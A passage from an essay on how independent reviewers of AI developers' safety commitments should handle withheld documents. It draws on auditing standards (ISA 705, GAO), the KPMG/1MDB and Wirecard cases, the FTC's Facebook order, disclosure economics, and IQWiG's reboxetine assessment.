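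The auditor may not add that the company kept commitment 7. Under ISA 705, an auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole may not give a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report, because the two would contradict each other. She also may not write that the company broke the six commitments, because she has no evidence that it did.

An auditor who disclaims an opinion must still describe any problem she found that would have led her to modify her opinion even if she had received every document. A late approval could be such a problem, for example if the minutes show that the committee approved one of the seven releases two days after it happened. Without this requirement, a company could hide a known breach by withholding so much that the auditor gave no opinion.

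In the example, the choice between a qualification and a disclaimer depends on which conclusions rely on the missing records, not on how many records are missing. If the company withheld only its list of release candidates, the reviewer could not be sure that the company had tested, retested or approved every model, and she might well have to disclaim because of that one document. In company accounts she could measure the gap as a share of net assets, but safety commitments have no common unit, so she has to show readers which conclusions depend on which records. Another reviewer might draw the table of dependencies differently and reach a different opinion.

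### Findings instead of an opinion

The disclaimer in the second case is accurate, but it omits most of the reviewer's work. She read minutes of seven releases, and her readers learn hardly anything from them.

US government auditors can tell their readers more. Under GAO's rules for performance audits, they do not have to reduce a whole programme to one opinion. Each finding rests on its own evidence. In the second case, such an auditor could write:

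"The minutes the company gave us record seven approvals, six before the release and one two days after it. We could not establish whether the company released other models, because it refused to give us its list of release candidates."

This is far more informative than a disclaimer. A reader learns that one approval was late, and that the six timely ones are weak evidence that approvals were usually on time, because the company may have handed over only its best minutes.

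Several of GAO's reporting rules help auditors avoid overstating findings like this. GAO says auditors should relate the cases they examined to the whole population, and limit their conclusions if they cannot project the results to it. They should describe important weaknesses in the evidence next to the finding as well as in the methods section, which fewer people will read. If readers could mistake a narrow audit for a broader one, auditors should state which issues they left out. GAO explains that describing the limits of the evidence shows readers how much responsibility the auditors are taking for the information.

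What should an auditor do if the evidence for a finding is too weak? GAO's *Requirements* rules out using it to support the finding anyway, and suggests four ways forward:

- She can look for corroboration from independent sources.
- She can change the audit's objectives or scope so that she no longer needs the evidence.
- She can narrow the finding until the evidence supports it, and describe what remains uncertain.
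- She can consider reporting the weakness itself as a finding.

The second option needs some care, because a reviewer who drops every question the company will not answer has in effect let the company choose the questions. She might start by asking whether the company tested all its models and end up reporting only that its committee keeps good minutes. GAO's rules would still require her to report any significant refusal of access and, where readers might otherwise be misled, the issues she left out, so readers could at least see that the audit had been narrowed.

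The fourth option depends on why the evidence is missing. If the company promised to keep a test log and admits that it never did, the reviewer can report that failure as a finding. If the company refuses to hand one over, she does not know whether it exists, so she can report the refusal but not a failure to keep records.

One disadvantage of findings is that companies can quote them selectively, whereas a disclaimer contains nothing favourable to quote. A developer could announce that independent auditors had found six approvals made before release, and omit the rest. The reviewer can make this harder by putting the limit in the same sentence as the finding: "In the minutes that the company chose to give us, six of seven approvals came before release."

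GAO's approach seems better for most reviews of AI developers. Investors want to know whether they can rely on a company's annual accounts as a whole, but a legislator or customer may care a great deal about two safety commitments and very little about the rest. The accountants' practice of working out how much else a gap in the records affects is still worth keeping. Without it, a report could present four findings about commitments 7 to 10 as if the six missing sets of records had no bearing on them.

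GAO's latest edition seems to have changed little about what auditors must do when documents are withheld. The changes listed in GAO's *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024) mostly concern how audit organisations manage the quality of their own work. DCAA's *2024 Generally Accepted Government Auditing Standards (GAGAS) Update* (2025), a memorandum from the agency that audits US defence contractors, says the revision does not affect how the agency performs its audits.

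### What people say in interviews

When a company withholds documents, it often offers a conversation instead. For example, the chief safety officer may refuse to share the test log but offer to meet with the reviewer and assure them that it is complete.

GAO allows auditors to use testimony, but they should evaluate its objectivity, credibility and reliability, and compare it with other evidence where they can. Auditors can use testimony to explain or corroborate a document, and use documents to check what a witness said. If the minutes record that the committee "noted the March results", someone who attended could explain whether the committee debated the results at length or only acknowledged them. In the second case, however, the officer's account would have to replace the log, and the reviewer has little to compare it with.

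GAO also expects auditors who use information from officials to find out what those officials did to make sure it was reliable. Here, the reviewer would ask the chief safety officer how he knows the log is complete. If he says his deputy compares it with the engineers' release system every month, she has a specific claim to check and could ask to interview the deputy or see one month's comparison. If he says nobody has ever complained, his assurance is weak evidence that the log is complete.

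If an auditor cannot corroborate what an official told her, she can still report it as the official's statement. It belongs in the summary of responsible officials' views that GAO's rules call for, not among her findings.

### What the auditor saw but cannot publish

A developer might let the reviewer read its whole risk assessment if she agrees to leave the details of its biological tests out of her report. The reviewer then has evidence that her readers can't see.

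GAO's *Reporting Confidential or Sensitive Information* calls for auditors to disclose that they omitted information and explain why this was necessary. The reference to the omitted information can be general, so "We omitted details of biological testing that could help someone build a weapon" would probably be enough. Auditors don't have to mention the omission if the material is not needed to meet the audit's objectives. They can also put the sensitive material in a separate report for the few people entitled to read it.

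The auditor must also consider whether the omission could distort the results or conceal improper conduct, and revise her wording if so. Suppose the biological section shows that the model exceeded the company's threshold and that the company released it without the safeguards it had promised. The reviewer could leave out the test questions and scores. But if she wrote only that the company "carried out biological testing before release", the statement would be true but would mislead readers. She could instead write that the company did not apply safeguards its own framework required, without explaining how the model exceeded the threshold.

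Readers of an audit report need to be able to tell whether the auditors read a section but cannot describe it, or the company did not let them read it. Someone independent has checked the material only in the first case. If the report marks both kinds of section as "confidential", readers cannot tell which ones were checked.

### KPMG and 1MDB

All these rules assume that auditors know what they are missing. The accounting firm KPMG has said it did not know what it was missing when it audited 1Malaysia Development Berhad (1MDB), a Malaysian state investment fund.

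KPMG audited 1MDB's accounts for the financial years ending in March 2010, 2011 and 2012. It lost the appointment on 31 December 2013, partway through the next year's audit, and said in a statement in Malay Mail (2018) that it had no access to information about the fund after that date. In 2018 a new government came to power and released a report on 1MDB by Malaysia's auditor-general, which had been an official secret since 2016. On 8 June 2018, after considering that report and other information, KPMG wrote to 1MDB and told it to take immediate steps to stop anyone from relying on the three audit reports.

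KPMG sent the letter more than six years after the last of those financial years ended. According to Bloomberg's *KPMG tells 1MDB to not rely on audit reports over 3 years*, KPMG wrote that the withheld information would have "materially impacted" its assessments. By then, the prime minister was trying to recover $4.5 billion that the fund might have lost.

Malaysiakini quotes the fund's board as saying that previous management had withheld relevant documents from KPMG. This may well be true, but both the new board and KPMG had reason to blame the old management. For KPMG, the obvious alternative is that its auditors should have noticed that something was missing. Bloomberg mentions that Britain's accounting regulator had recently criticised KPMG's British auditors for not challenging management enough, but this does not show that the Malaysian auditors were careless. The press reports don't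 establish whether more sceptical auditors would have noticed that documents were missing.

KPMG and 1MDB's next auditor, Deloitte, both withdrew their audit reports after public authorities had disclosed new information, not because their own audit procedures had uncovered the problem. The Sun's *KPMG tells 1MDB board 2010-2012 audit reports 'unreliable'* reports that Deloitte declared in July 2016 that nobody could rely on its audits for 2013 and 2014. By then, the US Department of Justice had gone to court to seize assets linked to the scandal.

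1MDB also withheld material from the auditor-general's staff, but they knew it was missing. Bloomberg reports that 1MDB did not give them its management accounts for the year ending in March 2015 or its statements from foreign banks, and that they could not examine its computers and servers to cross-check their findings. Their report identified possible anomalies in some of the fund's transactions and warned that limited access had significantly affected the findings. KPMG could not have warned its readers about documents it did not know it lacked.

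### Gaps the auditor does not know about

When an auditor becomes aware that management has restricted her work, ISA 705 requires her to ask management to lift the restriction and, if management refuses, to raise it with the board. If she never learns of the restriction, she won't take these steps and may give a clean opinion in good faith.

A developer that openly refuses to share an incident report may receive a qualified opinion, while one that removes a similar report from the folder before the reviewer arrives may receive a clean opinion. The developer that hid its report then looks better until somebody finds it. Auditing standards cannot correct this on their own, because they tell the auditor how to describe gaps she knows about. Something else, such as a legal penalty or an employee willing to speak, has to make hiding a document riskier than refusing to share it.

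The reviewer can still reduce the damage. She can apply GAO's question about reliability to the whole set of documents by asking who compiled it and from which system. A written representation from management that the set is complete would not reveal a missing report, but it would make it harder for management to claim later that nobody had asked. In her report, she can state what her conclusion rests on: "We reviewed the 41 incident reports that the company gave us. We could not confirm that there were no others."

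A private reviewer should also plan for having to withdraw a conclusion. Government auditors have rules for this in GAO's *Chapter 9*, which covers the discovery of insufficient evidence after a report's release, but a private reviewer needs to arrange it in her contract. KPMG sent its letter to 1MDB, and the fund's board made it public eighteen days later, after the government had changed. The old management, if still in charge, would have had good reason to keep the letter private. A reviewer who may publish only with the developer's consent could likewise know that her report is unreliable and be unable to tell the people who rely on it.

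## What work can stand in for a missing document?

When a developer refuses to hand over its test log, the reviewer may still be able to support the claim she wanted it for by using the alternative procedures that ISA 705 tells auditors to consider. KPMG's German firm used most of these procedures when it investigated the payments company Wirecard between October 2019 and April 2020, and it reported its findings in *Report concerning the independent special investigation* (2020). Wirecard collapsed two months later, so we can now see which checks were reliable.

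A check can replace a withheld document for one claim but not for another. Suppose a reviewer wanted a test log to show that staff tested all forty of last year's release candidates. Staff telling her how seriously they take testing wouldn't establish that. She should write down what she needed the document for before she looks for a substitute.

### Reading on the company's terms

A reviewer who reads the complete document under supervision can state from her own knowledge what it contains, but not that its contents are true. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing certain information on site to only part of the audit team, under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. It would be wise to send at least two people, so that their notes can be compared. Homewood and colleagues recommend an "audit trail" that records which files a reviewer opens. It is meant to protect the company, but the reviewer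 should ask for a copy because it is also evidence of what she read.

Supervised reading fails if the company prepares a milder version of the file for the auditor's visit. To check for this, she can look at the file's history or compare a passage with an email that quoted it at the time. A more common problem is haste, since an auditor with two hours to read ninety pages has only eighty seconds a page.

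If the company will only release a redacted copy, the reviewer can ask to set the rules for redaction. She might let the company hide the names of junior staff, the layout of security systems and instructions for making dangerous substances, but not dates, scores or objections from employees. The company would label each redaction with the rule that allowed it. She could then say, with some confidence, that the hidden passages were not relevant to her question.

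The company still applies the redaction rules itself, so an employee could label an embarrassing paragraph "security". The reviewer should therefore reserve the right to choose a few redactions and read the text beneath them on the company's premises. Employees who know she will check some redactions have a reason to label them honestly.

### Samples and walkthroughs

A sample needs a complete list of cases and a reviewer who is free to choose among them. Suppose staff skipped the tests for four of the forty release candidates. If the reviewer picks three at random and reads their logs, the probability that she picks only tested ones is:

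(36 × 35 × 34) / (40 × 39 × 38) ≈ 0.72

If the auditor reads three logs, she would miss the problem about 70 per cent of the time. Reading ten would lower that to 30 per cent, and she would need to read twenty-one to bring it below 5 per cent. Three logs are still worth reading, because if staff had skipped half the tests, she would miss that only about 12 per cent of the time. A small sample can support the claim that staff usually test their models, but not that they always do.

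An auditor can also choose suspicious cases, such as models released just before a competitor's launch. That makes her more likely to find a failure if there is one, but she can't generalize the result to the cases she didn't choose.

Sampling documents from a list fails when the list is incomplete. KPMG received the agendas of all meetings of Wirecard's supervisory board since January 2016 and used them to request extracts from the minutes. For the management board, Wirecard told KPMG that nobody took minutes and instead supplied a list of resolutions, from which KPMG requested individual ones. Wirecard then handed over a resolution that was not on the list, and KPMG concluded that it could not tell whether the list was complete.

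In a walkthrough, the reviewer follows one case from start to finish while the people responsible for each step show her what they do. She might follow a release candidate from the day engineers registered it to the day the safety committee approved it. A walkthrough can establish that a procedure exists and that staff know how to carry it out. However, staff may have rehearsed, and the walkthrough does not show that they follow the procedure when nobody is watching.

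Asking about the steps can also expose a badly designed check. KPMG asked how three Wirecard subsidiaries verified the sales figures they received from outside partners. Staff compared the figures with data on the partners' own platforms, so a partner could have passed the check by inflating both. They tolerated differences of up to 5 per cent and discussed discrepancies at quarterly meetings. KPMG received no written instructions for any of this, and learned that nobody had checked the commission rates against the contracts.

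### Separate interviews and independent sources

The reviewer may instead interview several people who did the work, separately and without a manager present. She should choose them from an organisation chart, not from a list of volunteers. Their accounts can support claims about what they personally saw or did. Homewood and colleagues observe that employees may tell reviewers about compliance problems they had not shared with upper management. Delay makes interviews less useful because it gives witnesses time to compare their accounts. Wirecard repeatedly postponed KPMG's appointments with key staff.

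Three people who agree are not always three sources. Suppose the reviewer starts out 0.7 confident that the developer tested every release candidate. She thinks an engineer would confirm this with probability 0.9 if it were true, and with probability 0.3 if it were false. These numbers are again invented. After one confirmation, her confidence rises to:

(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.63 / 0.72 ≈ 0.88

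If three engineers confirm a claim, and each relies on separate knowledge, the probability that all three are wrong is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027. The auditor's confidence in the claim rises to about 0.98.

But if all three learned about the testing from the same twelve slides, they will be right or wrong together. After hearing the first, she could predict what the other two would say, so her confidence should stay at 0.88, even after thirty more interviews of this kind.

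Most cases lie somewhere in between. The reviewer can find out how much the witnesses rely on the same source by asking each of them how they know. A witness who says "I ran the March tests myself" is a separate source, while one who says "it was in the release presentation" is repeating the slides. She can also ask about something the slides omit, such as which test broke and who fixed it. If two engineers independently name the same broken test, that is better evidence than a dozen witnesses repeating "every release candidate".

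Witnesses can also share a motive. Three engineers who ran different tests may still have the same reason to exaggerate, for example if their bonuses depended on releasing on time. Someone who left the company before the release, or who works for an outside laboratory, would be less likely to have that motive.

### Outside confirmation, reperformance and other auditors

In an outside confirmation, the reviewer directly asks someone outside the company who knows the answer. She might ask a contract laboratory when it delivered its biological test results. The company may first have to release the laboratory from a confidentiality agreement. A reliable reply would establish the delivery date, but not whether anyone at the company read the results.

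The reviewer should find the laboratory's address herself and have the laboratory reply directly to her. If the developer supplies the address or forwards the letter, it could forge the reply. Even a genuine reply may be weak evidence if the laboratory depends on the developer for most of its income.

Reperformance means doing a reported test again. If the developer provides the saved questions and answers and the scoring rules, the reviewer can score a sample herself. She can then support the claim that the reported score follows from the saved answers. Reperformance fails if the answers came from an older version of the model, because her scoring would match the reported score even though that score doesn't describe the version under review.

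KPMG recalculated the revenue that Wirecard reported from its partners, using the contracts and the partners' statements. It could check about 40 per cent of the revenue almost fully and another 35 per cent in part. For a further 12 per cent it could only judge whether the figures were plausible, and it could not check the remaining 13 per cent against the contracts. Even a perfect match would have shown only that somebody had applied the right rates to the reported sales, not that the sales took place.

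The reviewer may also rely on another auditor's report. She needs to know what the other auditor was asked, which evidence he examined and how strict his test was. His report can then support the claims he checked, at the level of confidence he reached. When KPMG looked into allegations about Wirecard's business in Singapore, it first judged whether the work of the company's auditor and several law firms suited its purpose, and did further work where it thought necessary. For four internal audits it received only the management summaries, so it again faced the problem of relying on a summary.

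Two auditors may also have relied on the same poor evidence. If a second auditor accepted the twelve slides as proof, his clean report adds no more than a report from one of the engineers who had read the slides.

### Wirecard

Wirecard, which processed card payments, used partner firms called third-party acquirers for part of its business. These partners were supposed to handle payments for customers that Wirecard referred to them. Wirecard counted the customers' fees as revenue and the partners' commissions as a cost. In 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that three partners had brought in just over half of the group's revenue in 2016 and 95 per cent of its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. The newspaper also looked into 34 names listed as customers of one partner. Eight of the companies had shut down before the sales in question, and fifteen others told it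 they had never heard of the partner. Wirecard replied that the names were labels for groups of customers.

The supervisory board hired KPMG to investigate. The table compares some of what KPMG asked for with what it received.

| KPMG asked for | KPMG received |
|---|---|
| Original transaction data for 2016–2018 | Screenshots of sales volumes and minutes of quarterly meetings with partners |
| Contracts between the partners and their customers | None; it saw only Wirecard's contracts with the partners |
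| Bank statements or bank confirmations for the trust accounts, 2016–2018 | Confirmations from the trustee who managed the accounts |
| The real customers behind the 34 names | Nothing for 2016–2018; for 2019, a list of 33 companies, of which KPMG found 32 in company registers |
| Evidence that Wirecard had checked the trustees' reliability | None |
| A final written representation from management | None; it had one earlier letter about the trust accounts |

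Some documents came months late, and nearly all were electronic copies that KPMG could not authenticate. Wirecard told KPMG that it had no formal minutes of the partner meetings in 2016 and 2017, but its auditor, EY (Ernst & Young), supplied minutes for both years on 23 April 2020, four days before the report. KPMG did not test the authenticity of documents that arrived so late. According to Accounting Today's *Wirecard says KPMG could not review all data for audit*, Wirecard blamed the pandemic for the delays and said that third parties controlled most of the missing data.

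The most important gap concerned money in trust accounts. According to Wirecard's books, the partners had paid about €1 billion into these accounts between 2016 and 2018. KPMG could verify €85 million of other payments from bank statements, although the statements came from Wirecard's own bank. For the €1 billion, it had only the trustee's confirmations. Wirecard's books agreed with them, but this added little support because its accountants had entered a single sum each quarter to match the balance the trustee confirmed.

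The trustee ended the relationship in late 2019 and stopped answering questions. A new trustee had reportedly moved the money to two other banks. In March 2020 a branch employee at one of them told KPMG that the accounts were held for Wirecard, but the statements KPMG had from both banks named only the trustee. EY then forwarded scans of letters from both banks, which named Wirecard companies as the true owners. KPMG wanted to hear directly from the departments that normally answered such enquiries, but the pandemic prevented this, and KPMG declined to vouch for the letters.

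KPMG reported that it could not determine whether the partner revenues for 2016 to 2018 existed. It called this "an obstacle to the investigation" and attributed it to weaknesses in Wirecard's organisation and, above all, the partners' unwillingness to cooperate. KPMG had compiled a long list of suspicious circumstances, but none of them proved that the revenue was invented, so it was right to report that it could not tell.

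One of KPMG's provisional results was more comforting. Wirecard had moved its partner business onto its own platform in 2019 and gave KPMG more than 200 million transaction records for that December. The records differed from the partners' statements by at most 0.017 per cent. KPMG had found no serious reason to doubt the records, but stressed that the work was unfinished and that it would not use it to draw conclusions about earlier years. It still planned to trace payments into the trust accounts and to ask individual merchants to confirm transactions. Merchants would have been a much better source, as long as KPMG reached them without Wirecard's help.

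On 28 April, Wirecard (2020) announced that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence for the allegations of balance-sheet forgery. Markus Braun, the chief executive, went further and said that KPMG had found the allegations "not true, full stop", Douglas Busvine of Reuters reported. Braun also told journalists that nobody had reason for "even the faintest doubts" about the account balances, according to the NZ Herald. Five days later, Wirecard argued in *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) that the revenues had been verified to the standard of an ordinary annual audit. It cited contracts, statements of account and balance confirmations, the kinds of evidence that KPMG had found insufficient.

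EY, too, seems to have disagreed with KPMG. PYMNTS, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that EY warned Wirecard that the special audit lacked context and could lead to wrong conclusions. Annual audits and forensic investigations have different standards, and KPMG said it sometimes demanded more because it had to trace transactions to their origin. That stricter test was reasonable once there were public allegations that the partner business was fictitious.

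On 18 June, Wirecard (2020) disclosed that EY lacked sufficient evidence for €1.9 billion in trust accounts, about a quarter of the group's balance sheet. It said someone appeared to have supplied "spurious balance confirmations" to deceive the auditor. Fortune (2020) reported denials from two Philippine banks, BDO and BPI. A week later Wirecard was insolvent. According to Kurier's *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard*, all the financial records for the accounts were forged, and some 50,000 shareholders lost €24 billion.

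Braun and two other former managers have been on trial in Munich since December 2022. Braun maintains that the partner business was real and that others stole the proceeds. dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026) reports that the presiding judge said in September 2026 that the court had found no sign that the business existed. If the judge is right, two sets of figures for December 2019 matched almost perfectly even though the payments never took place. The verdict is planned for 14 January 2027, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026).

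KPMG was careful not to endorse the revenue, but Wirecard still presented the lack of a conclusion as an acquittal. A reviewer in this position could open her summary with the unsupported claim: "We asked for bank statements showing that this money exists, and did not receive them."

### Facebook's privacy assessments

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, issued an order on 27 April 2020, the date of KPMG's report. The order limited how far an outside assessor could rely on statements by Facebook's managers.

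A 2012 FTC order required Facebook to maintain a comprehensive privacy programme reasonably designed to address privacy risks (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2020). In 2019 the US government alleged that Facebook had failed to do so and had misled users about how much control they had over their data. Facebook settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The settlement led to the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), from which two commissioners dissented.

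The order requires an independent assessor to examine the first 180 days of Facebook's programme and then report every two years for twenty years. No finding may "rely primarily on assertions or attestations" by Facebook's management. The assessor must identify the specific evidence behind her findings, including documents, samples, tests and interviews, and explain why it is sufficient. Facebook must give her everything relevant unless it can reasonably claim legal privilege.

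The order does not describe the assessments made under the 2012 order, so the restriction does not prove that the earlier assessor simply believed management. But the FTC promised in a fact sheet that the new assessor would be "stronger and more independent" and would have to "look under the hood", which suggests that it wanted more rigorous assessments than it had been getting.

The fact sheet forbids relying "solely" on what management says, while the order forbids relying on it "primarily" and applies to every finding separately. An assessor who took management's word on nine safeguards and tested only the tenth would not have relied solely on management, but she would still have broken the order.

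A rule against relying "primarily" on management's assertions is still hard to enforce. In the first assessment under the new order, the consulting firm Protiviti stated that it had not primarily relied on assertions by Facebook's management. The order requires every assessor to include such a statement, so readers learn little from it. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that Protiviti had worked "without relying on" management's assertions, omitting the qualifier "primarily".

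Protiviti found gaps and weaknesses in the programme, which is better evidence of independence. However, MLex notes that Facebook and the FTC redacted some details from the published version, so outsiders cannot fully judge the evidence.

The FTC still gives management's word some weight. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and its compliance officers must certify every quarter that the company is following the privacy programme. The commission's majority statement, FTC (2019), warns that false certifications would expose them to civil and criminal penalties. A written representation deserves more weight when the signer faces such penalties. A private reviewer could copy the FTC's wording into her contract, which would give her grounds to refuse if the developer pressed her to base a finding on a signed letter.

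### The substitution record

A reviewer who replaces documents with other checks should publish a record of what she replaced. The first row of the example is a reconstructed entry from KPMG's investigation, and the other rows are about the hypothetical developer.

| Document requested | Reason refused | Check performed | Claim still unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank statements for Wirecard's trust accounts, 2016–2018 | The former trustee no longer answered | Compared the trustee's confirmations with Wirecard's books | The money existed and came from the partners |
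| Risk assessment, 90 pages | "Describes our security systems" | Two reviewers read it under supervision and inspected the file's history | The test results in it are correct |
| Complete test log | "Trade secrets" | Read the logs of ten release candidates, chosen at random from a list of forty | Staff tested the other thirty |
| Safety committee minutes | "Legally privileged" | Interviewed three members separately; all three had attended | The committee saw every test result before it approved the release |

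The reviewer fills in the record in this order:

1. She names the document, dates the request and lists the claims that she expected it to support. She does this before she begins any substitute check, because afterwards it is tempting to remember having wanted only what the check could show.
2. She copies the company's reason word for word and dates it. If the company gives a different reason later, she adds it and keeps the first. Had Wirecard's denial that there were formal minutes for 2016 and 2017 gone into such a record, their sudden arrival would have stood out.
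3. She describes the check closely enough for someone else to judge its independence. For a sample, she states who compiled the list and who chose the cases. For an interview, she notes who else was in the room and how the witness knew the answer. For an outside confirmation, she records where she got the address and whether the reply reached her directly.
4. She crosses out the claims that the check supports and moves the rest to the last column.
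5. She shows the company the record before publication. A manager who sees "staff tested the other thirty" listed as unsupported may decide to release the remaining logs.

Before signing the report, the auditor compares each conclusion with the last column. She would have to remove "The developer tests every release candidate" because the third row does not support it. She could write instead that the developer had complete logs for all ten release candidates she chose. If the last column is empty in every row, she should check the record again, since few substitutes support everything the missing document would have.

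## What may a reviewer infer from a refusal?

A substitution record shows which claims a missing document has left unsupported. If a developer won't show its test log, many readers will go further and suspect that the log shows missed tests, and some will expect the reviewer to say so.

### Three responses to silence

Suppose the developer claims that it tested every release candidate and refuses to show the log. The only other evidence is a blog post in which the company describes its testing. The reviewer could respond to the refusal in any of these ways:

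- She draws no conclusion from it. She notes the refusal, sets it aside and judges the claim on the blog post, which favours the company.
- She treats the claim as unproven. It was up to the company to support the claim, and a blog post that it wrote about itself is not enough.
- She presumes that the hidden fact is unfavourable, which lawyers call an adverse inference. She reports that the company skipped some tests.

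Calling a claim unproven can have the same practical effect as drawing an adverse inference. If a developer withholds its test log, a hospital that buys only models with confirmed tests will reject the developer either way. But if the log later turns up and is complete, a reviewer who wrote "the company has not shown that it tested every candidate" will have been right at the time, while one who wrote "the company skipped some tests" will have been wrong.

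### The argument for presuming the worst

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. Suppose the safety testing of five developers deserves grades of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each developer knows its own grade and can prove it at no cost by publishing its test log. Customers prefer higher grades, know that every developer has a log, and cannot tell the silent developers apart.

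If nobody publishes, customers assume that each developer has the average grade, 3. The developers with grades 4 and 5 are better than that, so they publish. The silent developers now have an average grade of 2, so the developer with a 3 publishes too. That leaves grades 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so the developer with a 2 also publishes. Only the developer with a 1 is still silent, so customers can infer its grade.

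Economists call this process unravelling. No law forces anyone to publish, and yet customers end up knowing every grade.

The argument makes assumptions that often fail in audits. One is that the evidence can be verified. If a developer with a grade of 2 could send out slides claiming a 4, everyone would send slides, and doing so would prove nothing.

Presuming the worst from a refusal also requires that disclosure have no drawback beyond revealing a low grade. Suppose that publishing a log gives away trade secrets, and that each developer would rather lose 1.2 grades of reputation than lose those secrets. The developers with grades 4 and 5 still publish. The developer with grade 3 does not, because publishing would raise its reputation by only one grade, from 2 to 3, and its secrets are worth 1.2 grades to it. Customers who presumed the worst about it would be wrong by two grades.

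### When some parties cannot disclose

The accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the argument also weakens when outsiders cannot be sure that a silent party has anything to disclose. The same reasoning applies to a company that has the document but is not free to show it, for example because of an export control.

Suppose the quality of developers' testing is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Half of the developers cannot disclose, for reasons unrelated to quality, and outsiders cannot tell which ones. A developer that can disclose will do so if its quality is higher than outsiders assume a silent developer's to be. Developers below some cut-off, *t*, therefore stay silent even if they can disclose.

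Out of a thousand developers, 500 cannot disclose, and their average quality is 0.5. Of the 500 that can, 500*t* fall below the cut-off and stay silent, and their average quality is *t*/2. The average quality of all the silent developers is:

(500 × 0.5 + 500*t* × *t*/2) / (500 + 500*t*) = (1 + *t*²) / (2 + 2*t*)

A developer exactly at the cut-off neither gains nor loses by disclosing, so its quality must equal this average:

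*t* = (1 + *t*²) / (2 + 2*t*)

Multiplying out gives 2*t* + 2*t*² = 1 + *t*², or *t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0. The positive solution is *t* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

So 293 developers disclose and 707 are silent. Of the silent developers, 207 (29 per cent) are hiding something and the other 500 had no choice. An outsider who ignored the silence would estimate the silent developers' average quality at 0.5, which is a little too high, while one who presumed the worst would estimate it at 0, which is much too low.

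The result depends on how many developers are free to disclose. If a share *c* of them cannot disclose, the same steps give a cut-off of √*c* / (1 + √*c*).

| Developers free to disclose | Cut-off, which is also the average quality of the silent | Silent developers that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

A reviewer can infer little from a refusal until she has offered to read the log on the company's premises, accept redactions of security details and sign a confidentiality agreement. These offers remove most of the good reasons for refusing, so a company that still refuses is much more likely to be hiding something than one that turned down a blunt request for a copy.

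The assumption that inability to share a document is unrelated to quality may well be wrong. A company with alarming test results may be more likely to bring in lawyers, whose involvement can make the file privileged. Its refusal would then be a worse sign than the table suggests. But a developer that tests thoroughly for biological risk probably has more dangerous detail to protect than one that hardly tests at all. I would not expect these effects to cancel out exactly.

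### How people read silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory in the laboratory. One player, the sender, had private information and could disclose it to another, the receiver. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, so the information did not fully unravel. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were correct on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not seen, at least until they had repeated feedback.

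For the senders, then, staying silent was often sensible. Readers of audit reports probably get even less feedback than the receivers did, since they may read one report about a developer and never learn what was in the missing log. An article on VoxEU, a website where economists discuss their research, concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means. A reviewer can do the same for readers by stating which claims the refusal leaves unproven. A note saying only that "the log was unavailable" may leave readers as trusting as before.

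### "Facts available" in trade investigations

Trade authorities often have to decide without the cooperation of the company that holds the evidence. The WTO's *Agreement on Implementation of Article VI*, better known as the Anti-Dumping Agreement, treats a product as dumped if a company exports it for less than its normal value, which is usually its price in the exporter's home market. Investigators need the exporter's sales records to establish that price. If the exporter refuses to provide them, investigators may decide on the basis of the "facts available".

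Suppose a competitor complains that an exporter charges €100 at home and €70 abroad, and the exporter won't open its books. Under the agreement, investigators should treat second-hand information like the complaint with special caution. Where practicable, they should check it against independent sources such as published price lists, official import statistics and customs returns. If a price list shows €90, they might use that figure and find that the exporter undercut its home price by €20. If the real home price was €80, that finding overstates the gap by €10. The agreement allows for this outcome and includes a warning that a party that withholds information may get a less favourable result than if it had cooperated.

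The €90 still came from a price list. The refusal allowed the investigators to use weaker evidence than they would have liked, but they could not infer the price from the refusal itself.

US law goes further and allows the Commerce Department to choose the available facts that count against an exporter if it has not cooperated to the best of its ability. Here, that could mean using the €100 in the complaint. An exporter that did its best but lost its records in a fire should not be treated this way. The adverse choice is a response to the exporter's conduct, and it gives other exporters a reason to cooperate.

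Trade authorities need a rule like this because they have to decide whether to impose a duty and how large to make it. If missing records ended the investigation, exporters that were dumping would refuse to share them. A private reviewer can decline to reach a conclusion, so she has less need for such a rule. A regulator deciding whether to license a model is more like the trade authority.

### IQWiG and reboxetine

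The German institute IQWiG assesses drugs for the Federal Joint Committee, which decides what the country's statutory health insurance covers. Wieseler, McGauran and Kaiser (2010), in *Finding studies on reboxetine*, describe how their institute asks for evidence. It requests that a manufacturer sign a voluntary agreement with three parts:

- The manufacturer lists every trial of the drug that it has sponsored, published or not.
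- It supplies detailed documents, generally the clinical study reports, for the trials that IQWiG selects.
- It lets IQWiG publish all the relevant data that were previously unpublished.

The complete list stops the manufacturer from choosing which trials IQWiG hears about. IQWiG does not accept data on condition of confidentiality.

In 2009 IQWiG was assessing three antidepressants. GlaxoSmithKline provided everything IQWiG asked for on bupropion XL. Essex Pharma may not have disclosed all its trials of mirtazapine. Pfizer, which sold reboxetine, provided a list of published trials and the documents it had submitted to European regulators, but refused repeated requests for a complete list of unpublished trials. According to IQWiG's *Pfizer conceals study data* (2009), the company gave no reason.

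IQWiG searched the literature and found at least 16 trials of reboxetine, with about 4,600 patients, but it had usable data on only about 1,600 of them. In June 2009 it published a preliminary conclusion that it could not meaningfully assess the drug and that a benefit was therefore unproven. Pfizer replied in public that it had provided "sufficient data", meaning the data it considered suitable for the assessment.

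IQWiG was openly angry, and its director spoke of "deception through concealment", but it did not conclude that reboxetine failed to work.

Pfizer then handed over most of the missing data, which added ten trials to the assessment. Eyding, Lelgemann and colleagues analysed 13 trials of short-term treatment, with 4,098 patients, in *Reboxetine for acute treatment of major depression*. The data on 74 per cent of those patients had been unpublished. Seven of the trials compared rates of remission (almost complete recovery) on reboxetine and on placebo, and only one of the seven had been published in full.

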